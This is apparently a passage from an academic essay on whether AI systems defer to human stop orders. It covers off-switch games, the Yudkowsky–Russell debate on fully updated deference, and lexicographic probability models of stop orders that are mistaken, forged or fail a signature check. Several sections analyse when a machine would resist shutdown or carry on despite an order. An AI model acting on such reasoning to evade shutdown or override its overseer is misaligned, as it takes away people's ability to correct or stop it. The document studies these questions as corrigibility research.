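If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

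If asked about legacy code, she would block it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. A "stop" is therefore evidence in favor of the act, which violates the inequality that deference requires. Asking only about modern code also gives her information, because she can infer from the question that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the overseer has all the machine's information, even when neither of them knows the full state of the world. The machine never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving her more information does not always make the machine defer more. They show this with an example that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

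| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the machine's best policy is to ask every time, and the pair earn 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, and they earn 4/3. Seeing the whole number lets her block the one disastrous combination, code B on version 1.0, and allow code B on every other version. But she can do this only if she knows that every question is about code B, so the machine has to stop asking about code A.

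Letting the machine send messages to the human doesn't reliably make it defer more. If it can report everything it sees, an optimal policy is again to defer every time, and the pair would earn 2 in the file-deletion game. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which the machine has only a limited set of messages, and adding one more to the set makes a machine that always deferred almost never defer.

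In these examples, bypassing the overseer serves her best, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so behaviour that maximises it can still be worrying. They also grant that they have not shown how often games like theirs arise in real life. The examples are evidence against the general rule that machines defer more when people have more information, but they are weaker evidence for a forecast about any particular system.

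### A machine with the wrong model

The machine's model of the overseer may also be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes an early simulation of this problem, in which a person repeatedly gave orders to a machine that could follow them or not. Each round offered ten acts, each with ten numerical features. An act's value was a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knew the weights. She was more likely to order better acts but sometimes chose badly. The machine estimated the weights from all her orders so far and chose the act with the highest estimated value.

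With a correct model, this machine earned more than one that obeyed every order. It also became less obedient as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best available. Its eventual advantage was larger when she erred more often, but it took longer to appear because her orders were poorer evidence. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person never errs.

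In a further test, the machine had the wrong list of features. When the list lacked some that the person cared about, the machine obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the list included extra features that didn't matter, the machine obeyed more than one with the correct list and still did better than a blindly obedient one.

The difference arises because a machine of this kind follows an order only if some weighting of its features could justify it. If three acts have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weighting makes the middle one the single best choice. If a person orders that act for a reason that the machine's features leave out, she seems to be making a mistake. Extra features give the machine more ways to justify her orders.

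Milli and colleagues used this to build a check. The machine obeyed for the first ten rounds and recorded how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same act. Frequent mismatches suggested that its list of features was incomplete, in which case it kept obeying. This machine did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and, after the trial period, about as well when they weren't. However, the simulated person made errors of the same general kind as those in the machine's model, so the test was easier than one with a real person would be. Milli and colleagues recommend that machines err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

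### Several machines at once

With more than one machine, the value of asking also depends on what the others do. Dable-Heath and colleagues found regions in which a machine asks more as its overseer gets less reliable. These regions did not appear when, in both possible games, each machine had one best move whatever the other did. The researchers treat the regions as emergent behaviour and do not derive a general mechanism for them.

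In another model from the same paper, a machine defends a computer network against an attacker. It can make one of two moves or ask an overseer who has seen what the attacker did. The results for a perfect overseer and for one who answers at random are the same as in the off-switch game, and an overseer who always picks the worse move is never worth asking.

Averaged over all pairs of symmetric two-move games, the error rate the defender would tolerate rose almost linearly with its uncertainty about which game it was in. With three moves, the tolerated rate rose more slowly. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect that more attackers and more moves would generally make the defender less willing to ask. They leave open whether machines that keep learning would continue to defer.

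### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that if a machine can learn from its overseer without letting her decide, uncertainty about human preferences gives it no lasting reason to accept shutdown. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the argument and records an exchange about it with Stuart Russell, the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Russell defends assistance games, models such as the off-switch game in which a machine tries to maximise a human utility function that it doesn't know.

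In the essay's example, a machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with probability one third. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. Suppose that giving people exactly what they want is worth 1 and a wrong guess between the other two is worth 0. Picking either one then has an expected value of 0.5, and making half of each is also worth 0.5. If people would achieve, say, 0.7 without the machine, by the standard it is trying to meet, it does best to let them switch it off.

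But the machine can also avoid being switched off, find out which theory is true and then act on it, which is worth 1 minus whatever it loses by finding out. If that loss is less than 0.3, this is better than being switched off. Once the machine has learned everything worth learning, it has no further reason to defer. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist now. Good's theorem, which seemed to support deference, therefore supports listening to the overseer while keeping control. Making her behaviour uninformative wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine that could learn nothing from her choices would have little reason to let her make them.

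Russell replies that the example depends on a foolish prior. The machine ends up certain of something terrible only because its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips and staples. With a broad prior, it would converge on what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission while it learned. He also treats "do nothing and keep observing" as an act, so the machine should ask if it isn't sure that people would allow it. If that act is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. Even a prior that excludes the true utility function may include one that is only 0.1% different, and people might then get 99.9% of what they could have had.

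Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before the machine is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone can now state, the machine's average estimate of human values at that point would be so far off that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce a machine that was safe to leave in charge but still wouldn't let anyone correct it, so if the rule had even one error, that error would be permanent.

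In the off-switch game as first stated, Russell is right. Avoiding shutdown in order to learn is another act with some utility to the overseer. If she never errs, and the machine is trying to maximise her utility under a prior that includes her true utility function, she will allow the act whenever it is better than stopping, so the machine loses nothing by asking. The programmer in the story reaches for the switch because none of the machine's three theories includes what he wants.

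When the prior does exclude the truth, Yudkowsky's argument is hard to rebut. Suppose a plan is worth +10 on every consideration the machine can represent, but its true value is −30 because of a harm that none of the machine's hypotheses include. Once the machine has finished learning, it is certain the plan is worth +10. If the overseer says "stop", the machine can explain the order only as a mistake, so E[U | stop] stays at +10. Ten more such orders would raise its estimate of how often she errs but would not change its estimate of the plan's value.

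The simulation by Milli and colleagues partly supports both sides. Missing features made the machine disobey when it should have obeyed, as Yudkowsky would expect, while extra features made it more obedient, which supports Russell's broad prior. Russell's figure of 99.9% seems too optimistic, though, because a utility function can be nearly right about ordinary acts and badly wrong about an extreme one that exploits whatever the function leaves out. Yudkowsky predicts that every learning rule now available would end in disaster, but he offers no proof in the exchange. He agrees with Russell that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, so the search for such a rule is progress even if it doesn't make a machine easier to switch off.

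A machine whose deference rests on uncertainty will defer only while it believes the overseer has information it still lacks. That is harmless if its prior is good, but people want an off switch mainly in case the prior is bad. Adding the hypothesis that the machine's whole model is wrong creates the same trade-off between probability and stakes as the stop order did. Ranking hypotheses in a strict order removes that trade-off at the top level but not among the levels below.

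## Beliefs arranged in levels and the weakened continuity axiom

An ordinary maximiser trades gains in one state against losses in another because its preferences satisfy the continuity axiom. In 1991 Blume and colleagues replaced that axiom with a weaker one. They proved that a chooser whose preferences satisfy the weaker axiom and the other usual axioms behaves as if its beliefs formed a lexicographic probability system.

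### The axioms

They start from a version of expected-utility theory that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. There are finitely many states, and in each state an act gives the chooser a lottery with known odds, such as a 60% chance of recovering a file. Mixing two acts x and z with weight a gives, in every state, x's lottery with probability a and z's with probability 1 − a. The known odds provide a scale for measuring how much the chooser values outcomes and how likely it thinks the states are.

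The theory has five axioms.

- Order: the chooser can compare any two acts, and if it likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z.
- Independence: if it prefers x to y, it prefers a mixture of x and z to a mixture of y and z with the same weights.
- Nontriviality: it prefers at least one act to another.
- Continuity: if it prefers x to y and y to z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y and some other mixture of them is worse than y.
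- State independence: it ranks outcomes, and lotteries over them, in the same way in every state that is not Savage-null.

A chooser satisfies all five exactly when it maximises expected utility with some utility function and a single probability distribution.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) traces continuity to an old idea in economics that people will always give up some of one good for enough of another. It also reports the economist Marcel Richter's complaint that theorists may have adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. The 1991 theory keeps the axiom only within single states.

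| | Continuity | Conditional continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Acts it covers | Any x, y and z, where the chooser prefers x to y and y to z | Only those x, y and z that differ in a single state |
| What it requires | One mixture of x and z is better than y, and another is worse | The same |
| What follows for trade-offs | A gain in any state that is not Savage-null is worth some small chance of a loss in any other | The chooser trades outcomes against one another within a state, but may refuse to trade between states |

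The earlier example of a system that has received a stop order shows what continuity requires. Stopping and saving the work is worth 10 if the order is right and 6 if it is a mistake. A second backup would raise the 6 to 7. Carrying on is worth 0 if the order is right and 1,000,000 if it is a mistake. If the system gives a mistake a probability of one in a million, the second backup adds a millionth of a unit to its expected utility. Over making one backup for certain, the system will then prefer a gamble in which it usually makes two but sometimes carries on, provided the chance of carrying on is below about one in nine million. Continuity guarantees that some such chance exists, whatever the payoffs, as long as the system prefers two backups to one and one backup to carrying on.

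Conditional continuity allows the system to refuse the gamble at any odds. If it first compares options by their value when the order is right, a gamble with chance c of carrying on is worth 10(1 − c), which is less than 10 for every positive c. Less attractively, the same rule also lets the system risk the work for a tiny chance of stopping faster. Suppose a faster way of stopping would be worth 11 if the order is right. A gamble that stops the fast way with chance c, and otherwise stops and discards the work, is then worth 10 + c, so the system prefers it to saving the work, even when c is one in a billion.

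The usual continuity axiom still holds within a single state. For example, the saved work is worth 6 if the order is a mistake, so in that state the system values it exactly as much as a 60% chance of something worth 10 and a 40% chance of nothing.

### The representation theorem

A lexicographic probability system, or LPS, is a finite ordered list of probability distributions (p₁, …, p_K) over the same states. The chooser works out an act's expected utility at each level,

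EU_k(act) = Σ p_k(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state),

and so gives each act a list of K numbers. It compares two acts at the first level where their numbers differ, and ignores the rest, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter in which they differ.

Blume and colleagues prove that a chooser satisfies order, independence, nontriviality, conditional continuity and state independence exactly when one utility function u and some LPS represent its preferences in this way. The ordinary theory is the special case in which K is 1. Conditional continuity therefore allows a chooser to rank beliefs in levels, but a chooser that satisfies it may still be an ordinary maximiser.

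The proof starts within each state, where order, independence and conditional continuity are enough to give the chooser an ordinary utility function. State independence lets the chooser use the same function in every state. One can then replace each act with a list of utilities, one for each state, and look for a way to rank these lists.

The proof here relies on a 1954 theorem by the mathematician Melvin Hausner. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates it, a chooser that gives up continuity can still compare lotteries by expected utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers, compared lexicographically. Preferences that satisfy the other axioms but can't be represented by a single number must take this form.

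The 1989 overview sketches a geometric argument for where the levels come from. For every pair of acts where the chooser prefers one, the argument subtracts the worse act's utilities from the better one's, state by state. In the stop order, saving minus carrying on is (10, −999,994), and saving minus discarding is (0, 6). Independence makes these differences form a cone that excludes the origin, so some flat surface through the origin has every difference either on it or on its preferred side. The slope of the surface gives the weights of the states at the first level. Here the surface is the line where the first number is zero, so all the weight goes to the state in which the order is right. The difference (0, 6) lies on that line because saving and discarding tie at the first level. The argument is then repeated for the differences on the surface. Each round has one dimension fewer, so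 there are at most as many rounds as states.

The last step turns the weights into probabilities. A negative weight at the first level would mean that improving an outcome made an act worse, so those weights are all zero or positive and can be scaled to add up to one. Later levels may have negative weights, but adding a large enough multiple of the earlier levels removes them. This changes no choice, because acts are compared at a later level only if they tie on all the earlier ones.

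A chooser's beliefs can be only partly inferred from its choices. The utility function is unique apart from its zero and its unit, and p₁ is unique, but later levels are not. Suppose the first level gives probability 1 to the order being correct, and the second gives probability 1 to it being a mistake. A second level that gives each probability 0.5 would produce the same choices, because the second level matters only when two acts tie on the first, and those acts do equally well if the order is correct. The 0.5 is therefore not an estimate of how often the overseer errs. The shortest list of levels that represents the preferences never has more levels than there are states.

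### Faces, edges and corners

Blume and colleagues illustrate the theorem with bets on a die that can land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. The bettor's first level of beliefs gives each face a probability of 1/6, and her second gives each edge a probability of 1/12. She cares only about her expected winnings. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on the face marked 1. The other pays one dollar if it lands on the face marked 2 or on any edge.

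At the first level, the bets are worth v/6 and 1/6. She prefers the bet on face 1 if v is more than 1 and the other bet if v is less than 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie at the first level, and at the second level she prefers the bet that also pays on edges, so no value of v makes the two bets equally good.

An ordinary bettor always has such a prize. If she thinks the die lands on an edge once in 6,000 throws and is otherwise equally likely to land on any face, a prize of about $1.001 makes her indifferent. The edges are worth the extra tenth of a cent to her. The lexicographic bettor also values the edges, but less than any amount of money on a face.

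Blume and colleagues define "infinitely more likely" in terms of preferences. If two events don't overlap, the first is infinitely more likely than the second when no outcomes in the second can reverse a strict preference based on the first. In this sense, the die is infinitely more likely to land on a face than on an edge.

### How the theory secures admissibility

The bettor with two levels ignores corners altogether. She would be indifferent between taking and leaving a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the die lands on a corner. Taking it weakly dominates leaving it, so weakening continuity isn't enough to guarantee admissibility.

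She needs a stronger form of state independence that applies to every state, including Savage-null ones. By nontriviality, she prefers some outcome to another in at least one state. The stronger axiom requires her to have the same preference in every state, so no state can be Savage-null. In the representation, every state then has a positive probability at some level. For the die, a third level that gives each corner a probability of 1/8 is enough.

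Admissibility is easy to prove. Suppose that x is at least as good as y in every state and better in state s. Then the expected utility of x is at least that of y at every level, and strictly higher at the first level that gives s a positive probability. So x has the higher expected utility at the first level where the two differ, and the chooser prefers x.

In the ordinary theory, the stronger axiom rules out probability zero, which brings back the trade-offs between states. Blume and colleagues wanted to avoid this because of a problem in game theory. In an equilibrium where each player makes one definite move, a player expects her opponent to make his equilibrium move but may still want to protect herself in case he makes another. She has to treat his other moves as null in one sense, but not in Savage's.

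Ordinary expected utility satisfies a principle similar to admissibility. If a chooser likes x at least as much as y given each of several pieces of news, and prefers x given one of them, then it prefers x outright. But under this principle, a state to which the chooser gives probability zero is never a reason to prefer the better act. A walker who has ruled out rain can therefore satisfy the principle and still take the leaky umbrella. Admissibility compares the utilities of the outcomes themselves, even in states the chooser has ruled out.

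### A forged order

The stop order shows how the levels work together when the overseer's order can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose a third party may have forged the order. If it is forged, the forger might get hold of any saved work, so discarding the work is somewhat better than saving it, and carrying on is again worth a million.

| Act | The order is right | The order is a mistake | The order is forged |
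|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and save the work | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Stop and discard the work | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a system is ordered to stop. It can carry on, stop and save its work, or stop and discard it. Its beliefs have three levels. The first assigns probability 1 to the order being correct, the second to its being a mistake, and the third to its being a forgery. At the first level, both ways of stopping score 10 and carrying on scores 0, which rules out carrying on. At the second, saving scores 6 and discarding scores 0, so the system stops and saves its work without using the third level.

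If the last two levels swap places, the system assumes a forgery when it compares the two ways of stopping. Discarding the work then scores 4 and saving it scores 2, so the system stops and discards it. Replacing the million with a trillion would not change the choice in either case.

A designer who does not want to treat either error as infinitely more likely than the other could put both at the second level. If a mistake has probability m at that level and a forgery has probability 1 − m, saving is worth 6m + 2(1 − m) and discarding is worth 4(1 − m), so the system saves the work when m is more than a quarter. Within a level, the system maximises expected value as usual, weighing the errors by size and probability. This solves the earlier problem that a system giving every error zero probability could not choose between responses suited to different errors.

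When each level holds a single state, the designer needs only a ranking of the states, not probabilities. According to the 1989 overview, this closely resembles a rule David Kelsey studied for people who can rank states by likelihood but cannot assign them probabilities. They compare two acts in the most likely state, then in the next most likely, and so on until the acts differ.

The system's indifference to the million depends entirely on the first level. If that level gives a mistake any positive probability, the system will disobey once the stakes are high enough, as an ordinary maximiser would. The designer therefore has to set that probability to exactly zero. Zero makes more sense as a policy about which considerations may outweigh an order than as an estimate of how often overseers err, since any overseer with a long enough record has made mistakes.

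The axioms also leave open which states come first. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, uses an LPS to study how a cautious seller might design an auction or a menu of products without knowing her buyers. The first level contains only the states in which the seller's chosen design does worst, so the order reflects harm rather than likelihood. Kambhampati proves that, if there are finitely many available designs, a design is admissible and makes the worst case as good as possible if and only if it is best for some LPS of this kind that also covers every state.

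In the stop-order example, saving the work has its worst outcome if the order is forged, so a cautious designer might want to put forgery at the first level. The system would then keep working whenever it received a stop order. An LPS makes a system defer only if the state in which the overseer is right has all of the first-level probability, or nearly all of it when the stakes are modest.

### Infinitely small probabilities

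Blume and colleagues also prove that a single probability distribution can represent the same preferences if some probabilities may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Infinitesimals belong to number systems that extend the real numbers and follow the same rules of arithmetic. Utilities remain real numbers, and under the stronger form of state independence every state has a positive probability.

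To turn three levels into one distribution, choose an infinitesimal ε and give the levels weights of 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε². In the stop order, with a mistake at the second level and a forgery at the third, the expected utilities are

- stop and save: 10 − 4ε − 8ε²
- stop and discard: 10 − 10ε − 6ε²
- carry on: 1,000,000ε + 1,000,000ε².

Carrying on has an infinitesimal expected utility, so both ways of stopping beat it. Saving beats discarding by 6ε − 2ε², which is positive because ε² is infinitely smaller than ε.

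An ordinary maximiser disobeys when the probability that an order is mistaken exceeds 10 / (M + 4), where M is the value of carrying on after a mistaken order. An infinitesimal probability is below this threshold for every real M, so the system keeps deferring however high the stakes. This holds only if utilities are real numbers. If carrying on could be worth 20/ε, its expected utility would be at least 20, and the system would disobey.

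Infinitesimals make some calculations easier, because one can add, multiply and divide them like ordinary probabilities. But the mathematics is less familiar and, as with the later levels of an LPS, choices don't fully determine some of the numbers. Two such distributions can represent the same preferences even if the probabilities they assign to each state differ by an infinitesimal.

The idea extends well beyond finite lists. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) study preferences over gambles with real-valued payoffs on any set of states. They prove that if someone can compare every pair of gambles and her preferences are coherent, she ranks gambles by an expected value written as a series of real multiples of powers of an infinitesimal. Her preferences need not be continuous, and the payoffs need not be bounded.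 The sign of such a series is the sign of its leading term, so comparing two series again means comparing them level by level.

Coherence here means that no combination of the trades she accepts leaves her worse off, and the result depends on what counts as worse off. The statistician Bruno de Finetti ruled out only combinations that lose at least some fixed amount in every state. By that standard, she may assign no value to a ticket that pays only if the overseer is mistaken. Pedersen and Alexander also consider a stricter standard, under which assigning the ticket no value is incoherent because she may not accept any combination that loses in some state and gains in none.

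Ordinary probabilities that shrink towards zero give much the same result without infinitesimals. Let the probability of a correct order be 1 − r, of a mistake r(1 − s), and of a forgery rs. Kambhampati uses earlier work in game theory to show that an act is best under an LPS exactly when, for small enough values of numbers like r and s, it beats every act that isn't best. In the stop-order example, saving the work is best when r is below about one in 100,000 and s is below three quarters.

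For any finite menu of acts, some ordinary distribution leads to the same choices as the LPS, but no single distribution does so for every menu, because higher stakes call for a smaller r. A designer who knew in advance everything the system could do, and what each act was worth in each state, could use an ordinary distribution that gives error a very small probability. Levels are useful when the designer doesn't know how large the stakes will be or doesn't trust the system's estimate of them.

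### Where the representations part

Another way to deal with events of probability zero is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that the probability of A given B can have a value even when B has probability zero. De Finetti and Karl Popper proposed this in the 1930s. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern compares these conditional probabilities with LPSs and with infinitesimal ("nonstandard") probabilities.

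With finitely many states, LPSs and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent in the sense that every LPS has an infinitesimal distribution that ranks all real-valued acts the same way, and vice versa. Halpern's version of this result is slightly stronger than the 1991 version because a single infinitesimal distribution works for all utility functions, whereas the 1991 theorem allowed the distribution to depend on the chooser's utility function.

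Conditional probabilities are less expressive than LPSs. On a finite set of states, they correspond only to LPSs whose levels cover separate states, which Blume and colleagues call lexicographic conditional probability systems. Suppose the first level of a bettor's beliefs assigns equal probability to a coin landing heads or tails, and the second assigns probability 1 to heads. She prefers a dollar on heads to a dollar on tails, but she prefers tails if it pays any more than heads, even one cent. Conditional probabilities can't describe these preferences. If heads were more probable by any positive real amount, she would still prefer heads when the bonus on tails was small enough. If the two were equally probable, she would have no reason to prefer heads when the prizes were equal.

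With infinitely many states, LPSs and infinitesimal probabilities are no longer equivalent. Every LPS still has an infinitesimal counterpart, but some infinitesimal distributions have no LPS counterpart. For example, if a whole number is drawn at random with all numbers equally likely, an infinitesimal distribution can give each number probability ε, so a set of five numbers gets 5ε and a set of four gets 4ε. No LPS can represent this, because the first level that gave any number a positive probability would have to give every number that same probability, and enough of them together would exceed 1.

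Countable additivity is the rule that the probabilities of an endless series of separate events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Requiring it restores the match between conditional probabilities and LPSs, as long as each level rests on events to which all earlier levels gave probability zero, but it does not restore the match with infinitesimals. As a counterexample, Halpern gives an infinite series of states the probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, and so on. In the finite case, one could remove negative weights at the second level by adding a multiple of the first, but here no multiple is large enough because the real parts shrink faster than the multiples of ε.

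Without countable additivity, conditional probabilities can express some beliefs that LPSs can't, and vice versa. For example, someone might consider every whole number infinitely less likely than the next. Conditional probabilities can describe this belief, because within any finite set the largest number gets probability 1. An LPS can't describe it, because an LPS needs a first level, and here the level for each number would have to come after the level for the next number.

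| | Finitely many states | Infinitely many states |
|---|---|---|
| LPSs and infinitesimal probabilities | Equivalent | Infinitesimal probabilities are more general |
| LPSs and conditional probabilities | LPSs are more general | LPSs are more general with countable additivity, and neither is more general without it |
| Infinitesimal and conditional probabilities | Infinitesimal probabilities are more general | Infinitesimal probabilities are more general |

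A model of a stop order needs only a few states, so a designer can usually pick whichever representation is easiest to program. Infinite sets of states become hard to avoid when a model includes beliefs about beliefs. If the states describe what the overseer believes about the system, what she believes it believes about her, and so on, a complete description may need infinitely many states even when each side has only two moves. Halpern makes the same point about finite games.

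The 1991 theorem covers only finitely many states and levels, and uses the same utility function at every level. Cruz Sanchez (2016), in *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, allows infinitely many of both and lets the chooser's attitude to risk vary between levels. A system could then rank outcomes that are certain the same way at every level, but become more wary of gambles once it assumed that the overseer was mistaken. This more general theorem needs a stronger premise. Cruz Sanchez assumes from the start that the chooser compares acts lexicographically across a family of events, whereas Blume and colleagues derive the levels from a weakened continuity axiom.

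All of these representations are subject to a discontinuity that Halpern describes, which can arise with only three states. Suppose that the first level gives state A a probability slightly below 1/3 and state B exactly 1/3, while the second favours A. The chooser prefers a bet on B however close the probability of A gets to 1/3, and switches to A only when the two are exactly equal. Payoffs can cause the same jump. If saving the work lowers the payoff by a thousandth of a unit when the stop order is right, the system discards the work. It still does so if the loss is a billionth of a unit, and saves the work only if the loss is exactly zero.

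## Evidence of a mistake, and several overseers at once

Besides breaking ties, the later levels of an LPS determine what a system should believe after it observes something its main theory assigned probability zero. Bayes' theorem can't do this because it would require dividing by zero.

*Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) gives a small example of why a plan for such an event matters. A chance move ends the problem with probability one, giving the agent a utility of 1, and leads with probability zero to a choice between 2 and 0. Planning to take the 2 or the 0 has the same expected utility of 1, so an ordinary maximiser may adopt either plan, although it would never take the 0 if it reached the choice.

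An agent can't put off decisions about branches of probability zero until it reaches them if someone else's decision depends on its plan. In Hammond's other example, one player can end a game so that both get 1, or pass to a partner who can give them both 2 or both 0. If the first player is certain to end the game, the partner loses nothing in expectation by planning to pick 0. That plan makes ending the game sensible, and both players get 1 when they could have had 2. An overseer deciding whether to hand over a task is in a similar position to the first player, since she needs to know what the system would do in cases it considers practically impossible.

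Blume and colleagues give a rule for updating an LPS when the chooser observes an event E:

1. Drop every level that gives E probability zero.
2. In each remaining level, rule out the states outside E and divide the probabilities of the others by that level's probability of E.

The remaining levels keep their order. If no state is Savage-null, at least one level survives whatever the chooser observes.

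They prove that the updated LPS matches the chooser's preferences between acts that differ only within E. Outcomes outside E are the same for both acts, so they cancel at every level. A level that gives E probability zero then produces a tie, and dividing the other levels by positive numbers changes no comparison. So if E happens, the system will still prefer what it planned to do in that case.

### A failed signature check

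Suppose every stop order carries a digital signature, which the system checks. As before, the order may be right, mistaken or forged. The system can stop and save its work, stop and discard it, or carry on. Saving is worth 10 if the order is right, 6 if it is mistaken and 2 if it is forged. In the same three cases, discarding is worth 10, 0 and 4, and carrying on is worth 0, a million and a million. The system's first level gives probability 1 to the order being right. Its second level gives probability 0.8 to a mistake and 0.2 to a forgery. Before the check, saving and discarding both score 10 at the first level, while carrying on scores 0. The second level breaks the tie, since saving scores 5.2 there and discarding 0.8, so the system would stop and save its work.

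The overseer signs her mistaken orders the same way as her correct ones, so both fail the check equally often. A forged order fails only 90% of the time, because a forger occasionally has a stolen key.

Suppose a genuine order can never fail, and this order fails. The first level gave zero probability to a failure, so the system drops that level. At the second level, only a forgery could have produced the failure, so the probability of a forgery rises to 1. Carrying on now scores a million, so the system carries on.

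Now suppose instead that 1% of genuine orders fail, perhaps because a key has expired or a message was damaged. The first level gave a failure probability 0.01, so the failure doesn't rule that level out, and it still gives probability 1 to the order being right. At the second level, a mistake and a failure together had probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and a forgery and a failure had 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After updating on the failure, a mistake has probability 0.04 and a forgery 0.96. Carrying on still scores 0 at the first level, so the system stops. At the second level, discarding the work now scores 3.8 and saving it scores 2.2, so the system discards it.

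| | First level | Second level | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | Order right | Mistake 0.8, forgery 0.2 | Stops and saves the work |
| After a failure, if genuine orders never fail | Dropped | Forgery 1 | Carries on |
| After a failure, if 1% of genuine orders fail | Order right | Mistake 0.04, forgery 0.96 | Stops and discards the work |

With a 1% failure rate, the evidence changes which error the system guards against but not whether it obeys. The same would be true if genuine orders failed only once in a billion times, or if the order had failed ten separate checks. If the checks are independent, the first level gives ten failures a probability of one in a hundred million trillion, which is still not zero. Most people would have concluded much earlier that the order was forged.

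An ordinary maximiser adjusts its probability of forgery as evidence arrives, and disobeys once that probability exceeds a threshold, here roughly one in 100,000. If it starts at one in a million, and we leave honest mistakes aside, it obeys before the check. A single failed check is 90 times as likely if the order is forged as if it is genuine, so a failure raises the probability to about 90 in a million and the system disobeys.

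### What the first level must allow for

An LPS with a trusting first level therefore keeps the system bound by the order after any observation that has positive probability at that level, and releases it at once after any observation that has probability zero. The designer has to decide in advance which observations get probability zero.

A careless designer could easily put too much in the second group. If she forgets that keys expire, the system will be free to ignore a genuine stop order whose key has expired. An intruder who could not forge an order might still keep the system running by damaging a genuine one. The system also can't return to its first level if an engineer later explains that the key had just expired, because updating never restores a dropped level.

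The opposite policy is to give every observation some probability at the first level. No evidence could then lead the system to disobey, not even a video of the forger at work.

The designer could compromise by putting "the order is right but fails the check" at the second level, beside mistakes and forgeries. After a failure, the system would then weigh these cases by probability. Suppose it thinks 99% of failures come from right orders and 1% from forgeries. Carrying on is then worth 10,000 and discarding just under 10, so the system carries on. This compromise brings back the old trade-off between probability and stakes. To keep the system obedient through a false alarm when the stakes are high, the designer has to put the false alarm at the first level.

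It would make sense to reserve probability zero for observations that are very hard to produce by accident or on purpose, such as a properly signed message from the overseer withdrawing the order. Any other observation that might accompany a right order, however odd, would need a nonzero probability at the first level. These observations would be hard to list in full for a system that works in an unfamiliar environment.

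### When one event is infinitely more likely than another

A designer who wants complete trust might have the system treat an order as infinitely more likely to be right than wrong, in Blume and colleagues' sense. If the system then strictly prefers one action to another assuming the order is right, nothing that would happen if the order were wrong could reverse that preference.

Outcomes after a wrong order could still break ties. In the ordinary theory, an event that is infinitely less likely than another has probability zero, so its outcomes cannot even break ties.

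The first level can give "wrong" probability zero without making "right" infinitely more likely than "wrong". Blume and colleagues show this with the example of a coin that may land on its edge.

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second level | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than edge, but "heads or tails" is not. Suppose one bet pays 2 on heads and another pays 1 on heads or tails. Both are worth 1 at the first level. At the second, the bet on heads is worth 1 and the other 0.5, so the bettor prefers the bet on heads. If the other bet also pays 2 on edge, its value at the second level rises to 1.5, and the bettor prefers it instead. The prize on edge has reversed a strict preference between bets on heads and tails.

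This happens because heads has weight at both levels. A system's beliefs about a stop order can overlap in the same way. Suppose the order may be right because a machine is overheating or because someone has broken into the network. These two reasons correspond to heads and tails, and a mistaken order corresponds to edge. The system still stops, because carrying on loses at the first level, so the overlap can affect only how it stops. What would happen after a mistaken order could reverse a preference about how to stop that the system holds on the assumption that the order is right.

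One way to remove the overlap is to split heads into two states, one in which the toss is honest and one in which someone has rigged it to land on heads. Honest heads then has weight only at the first level, and rigged heads shares the second level with edge. But Blume and colleagues point out that if nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so the chooser's preferences can't reveal their separate probabilities.

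### A chain of theories

The beliefs in the signature example form a lexicographic conditional probability system, or LCPS, because their levels don't overlap. The first level covers correct orders, and the second covers mistakes and forgeries.

To characterise these systems, Blume and colleagues use a continuity axiom that is stronger than conditional continuity and weaker than the ordinary axiom. It requires some way of dividing the states into groups such that

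- the ordinary continuity axiom holds for preferences given each group, and
- each group is infinitely more likely than the next.

The chooser may therefore refuse trade-offs between states in different groups, but not between states in the same group. This condition, order, independence, nontriviality and the strong form of state independence all hold exactly when the chooser's beliefs form an LCPS.

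The chooser's preferences then determine every level uniquely, not just the first. And one event is infinitely more likely than another exactly when, given that one of the two has happened, every level that matters for the first event comes before every level that matters for the second.

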